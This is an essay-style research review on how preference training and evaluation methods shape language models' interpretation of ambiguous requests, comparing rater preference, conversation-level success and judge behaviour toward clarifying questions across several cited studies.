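A model is biased in one sense if it has a prior, meaning an expectation about which readings of a request are likely before it sees any other clues. Any model that interprets unclear requests needs a prior. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could be about the American state or the country, and a model without a prior could not rank the two readings.

In the other sense, a biased model repeatedly misreads what users mean in the same direction, even though better use of the available information would have avoided the mistakes. A model that answers "Atlanta" to an American student's question about Georgia, with no other clues, is using a prior, but it is making a systematic error if it regularly gives that answer to people who have just asked about flights to Tbilisi.

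The strength of a model's prior about what users mean doesn't determine its accuracy. Researchers can tell whether preference training biases a model toward the right interpretations only if they know what users meant, but a benchmark often contains only what users typed.

### Four scores for the same model

A test of how a model handles unclear requests could measure at least four things:

- *Rater preference* is how much people like a reply when they see it.
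- *Success after the whole conversation* is how well the user's need has been met by the end, including any questions and answers along the way.
- *Match to the spread of intentions* is how closely the model's choice of readings follows the proportions of users who mean each one.
- *Ease of steering* is how readily the model switches to another reading when the user indicates it.

The table applies the first three to the Mercury example, in which 60% of users mean the planet. The middle column shows the model before training. The other two columns use the same formula with $\beta$ at 0.1, but the reward for the clarifying question is 0.5 when raters judge the question alone and 0.9 when they judge the whole conversation.

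| Measure | Trained on single replies | Before training | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for the reply alone | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average value after the whole conversation | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Planet's share of direct answers about one subject | 91% | 57% | 91% |

Training on single replies improves both satisfaction scores. Raters comparing a reply from the trained model with one from the untrained model would choose the trained model's about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Training on whole conversations produces by far the best results for users, but the resulting model would rank last in a test of first replies.

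Both kinds of training move the share of direct answers that are about the planet away from the true 60%. This share leaves out clarifying questions and answers that cover both subjects, so it describes only part of each model's behaviour. It is also a poor guide to user satisfaction, and matters more for estimating what a population of users wants. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this share from *coverage*, which measures only whether a model can produce the full range of valid answers, however often it gives each one.

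Steering needs a separate calculation because the user's hint changes the prompt. Suppose the user adds "for my chemistry homework", and the untrained model then writes about the element 60% of the time, writes about the planet 10%, covers both 10%, and asks a question 20%. If raters also judge replies to requests with this hint, the element answer gets a reward of 1 and the planet answer gets 0. With the other rewards unchanged, training on single replies raises the share of element answers to 99%.

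If raters judged only the request without the hint, the model might apply the same preferences to both prompts. The element answer would then fall to 15%, below the planet answer's 19%. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training resembles this second case. Ordinary preference data includes many requests with useful context, so it could make steering easier on some subjects and harder on others.

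### When judges know more about the user

Judges can't tell whether an answer suits a user if they don't know what the user needs. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 18% of them as missing essential information and only 2% as ambiguous. An overall score on such datasets therefore shows very little about how models handle ambiguity.

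The researchers selected 1,881 requests that three models agreed needed more context, then had models write follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". They compared verdicts when nobody had this context, when only the judges had it, and when the models writing the answers had it too. These are the results for GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash, with ties making up the rest:

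| Who had the context | Human judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini | AI judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

The second row is the clearest test of how context affects the judging, because the models' answers were the same as in the first. When only the judges had the context, the AI judges switched from Gemini to GPT-4o, but the human judges barely changed their preferences. The human judges favoured GPT-4o when the models also had the context, but the answers were then different, so the comparison partly measured how well each model used the extra information.

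The human results come from at most 100 requests in each row, so Gemini's lead without context could easily be chance. The contexts were also invented, so the results show that a judge's verdict can depend on the kind of user they have in mind, but not which model better served the people who wrote the requests.

Context also increased agreement among judges. Agreement rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points among AI judges across the three pairs of models tested, and by about 3 to 9 points among people, though the increase among people was statistically significant for only one pair. Judges with context gave fewer reasons based on style, tone or length and more based on content.

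Malaviya and colleagues used the same method to look for systematic error in default answers. Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's answers were to different kinds of user, and gave higher ratings for people with Western backgrounds, middle or high incomes and a basic knowledge of the subject. On a small sample, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. Malaviya and colleagues treat the pattern as a possible bias that needs stronger human evidence. They tested finished models, so the result can't show whether preference training caused the pattern.

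### How judges score clarifying questions

The scores in Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences suggested that AI judges tend to favour an immediate answer. The researchers also looked at WildBench, a test that uses real user requests. In six cases where the task was underspecified and one model asked for clarification, the model that asked lost five times. Six cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with those scores.

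These judges also seem poor at detecting when people would disagree. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided human raters and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters were divided (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

Evidence on human judges is less direct. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared the labels with people's choices. Their measure, *strength*, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers:

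$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = 2p - 1$$

Here $p$ is the share of those pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait. A strength of zero means the trait does not predict people's choices. Ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03, which was enough to put it among the five most discouraged traits. If the trait distinguished the answers in half of all pairs, people would have chosen the answer with the follow-up question in 47% of those pairs instead of 50%.

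That effect is small, and questions may not be the cause. The trait includes polite offers of more help as well as requests for missing information, and it may occur alongside something else that people dislike. Other traits in the same data had larger effects that would also favour a confident guess. Confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had one of −0.05.

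### Satisfied users and successful ones

Judging a model at the end of the conversation avoids penalising it for asking a question before the user has answered. But this can introduce a different error, because people may check the assistant's answer less carefully after being asked a question. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half received a recommendation straight away.

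The researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance. Each person saw one that met every stated requirement and two that broke a requirement, for instance by offering delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one week. All three respected any preferences the person had just expressed.

| Result | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
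| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations matched their preferences better. But they also accepted more recommendations that broke the rules they had been given. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

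A satisfaction score would count most of this as a benefit of asking. The same concern applies to Wu and colleagues' trial, where users of CollabLLM were more satisfied and finished sooner. Those two results alone don't show whether the assistant saved people work or made them check less. Zheng and colleagues could measure the difference because they knew where they had put the mistakes.

Final accuracy is also an incomplete measure. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten turns with a simulated user who answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. The table compares GPT-5.4 with no special instruction to GPT-5.4 told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. It covers factual questions from AmbigQA and chart requests from nvBench 2.0.

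| Measure | AmbigQA, no instruction | AmbigQA, told to ask | nvBench, no instruction | nvBench, told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Average turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 1.83 | 2.30 |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Requests handled with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions | 31.8% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 29.6% |

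Asking for clarification greatly reduced wrong assumptions but had little effect on final accuracy, partly because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption. If real users missed those mistakes, guessing would lead to more wrong results. On the last measure, asking made GPT-5.4 look worse on factual questions and better on charts.

Dutta and colleagues then wrote a more selective instruction, based on conversations where the model had guessed too readily or asked too many questions. It raised the last row to 39.5% on AmbigQA and 32.0% on nvBench while leaving accuracy about the same as with no instruction. The model's weights did not change, so testing it with only one instruction would have misrepresented what it could do.

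AI judges appear more reliable when they assess the final answer, although the evidence is limited. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared final answers from 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 pairs equally good. They agreed with the AI judge on 41 of the other 57 (72%). Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-5, experts and ordinary users reached broadly similar verdicts when they compared CLAIM's first replies with those of other models.

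### Giving the base model a fair chance

A base model can fail a test because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request, and adding a few examples to the prompt may reveal an ability it seemed to lack. Researchers who test it with only an instruction may therefore wrongly conclude that it is less capable than a chat model.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, an elicitation method that puts a general instruction and three fixed examples in the prompt. The example answers follow the style of a chat assistant, with a friendly opening, detailed points and a summary. The researchers report that, on 1,000 varied instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which also had RLHF.

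They also examined how fine-tuning had changed the models' choice of words. They had Llama-2-7b-chat write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of these were words such as "However" and "Thank" that affect style more than content. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant.

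This method could miss a large change in how a model interprets a request. Once the chat model has written "Mercury is the planet closest to the", the base model will also predict "Sun", even if it would have started with the element. The first few words often determine whether an answer asks for clarification, covers both subjects or chooses one. Lin and colleagues found that the models differed most near the start of an answer.

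URIAL's examples also show the base model how to behave. If all three examples answer the user directly, they encourage the model to do the same and never show it asking a clarifying question. A fair test of ability would therefore include examples of clarifying questions in both models' prompts, while a test of what people experience by default would use each model as they normally find it.

Lambert rejects the broader idea that a little instruction tuning can replace RLHF. He writes that many early papers after ChatGPT's release claimed to approximate RLHF this way, but later work repeatedly found preference training hard to replace when developers need the best performance. His argument is about overall quality, so it doesn't show whether a well-prompted base model would interpret unclear requests as well as a preference-trained one.

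How a model is prompted matters for finished chat models too, since those that Su and Cardie tested mentioned ambiguity mainly when asked about it. When these models explained why a question was ambiguous, they were more likely than people to cite a name shared by several people or things, and less likely to cite a scope left open, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" A test made up mainly of shared names could therefore overstate how well these models detect ambiguity in ordinary use.

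### Which comparisons isolate preference training

Even a good measure can't show what caused a difference if the models differ in too many ways. The table lists study designs from weakest to strongest evidence about preference training.

| What the study compares | Example | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Su and Cardie's ten models | Size, pre-training, any stage of post-training, or the developer's instructions |
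| A base model and its released chat version | Sorensen and colleagues' three pairs | Any part of post-training |
| Versions of one model saved before and after the preference stage | Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3 | The preference stage as a whole, including its prompts, judgments and training method |
| Training runs that differ only in the preference judgments | Wu and colleagues' rewards for different numbers of future turns | The judgments themselves, apart from chance differences between runs |

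Comparing saved versions of a model can show that adding a preference stage changed its behaviour, but the result may not hold for preference training in general, because another developer might use different prompts or reward different answers. Some of the change could also have come from more training of any kind, so this design would be strongest with an added run that continued SFT for as long as the preference stage lasted.

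One proposed explanation for why models don't ask clarifying questions is that raters score those questions too early. Training runs that differ only in the judgments can test this. Wu and colleagues' experiment, although a simulated user supplied the later turns in it, comes closer to this design than Zhang, Knox and Choi's.

A stricter experiment would use real people and give the same raters the same requests and candidate replies. One group of models would learn from ratings made before the user responded, and the other from ratings made afterwards. The researchers would repeat each training run several times and test every model on all four measures, using requests whose writers had said privately what they meant.
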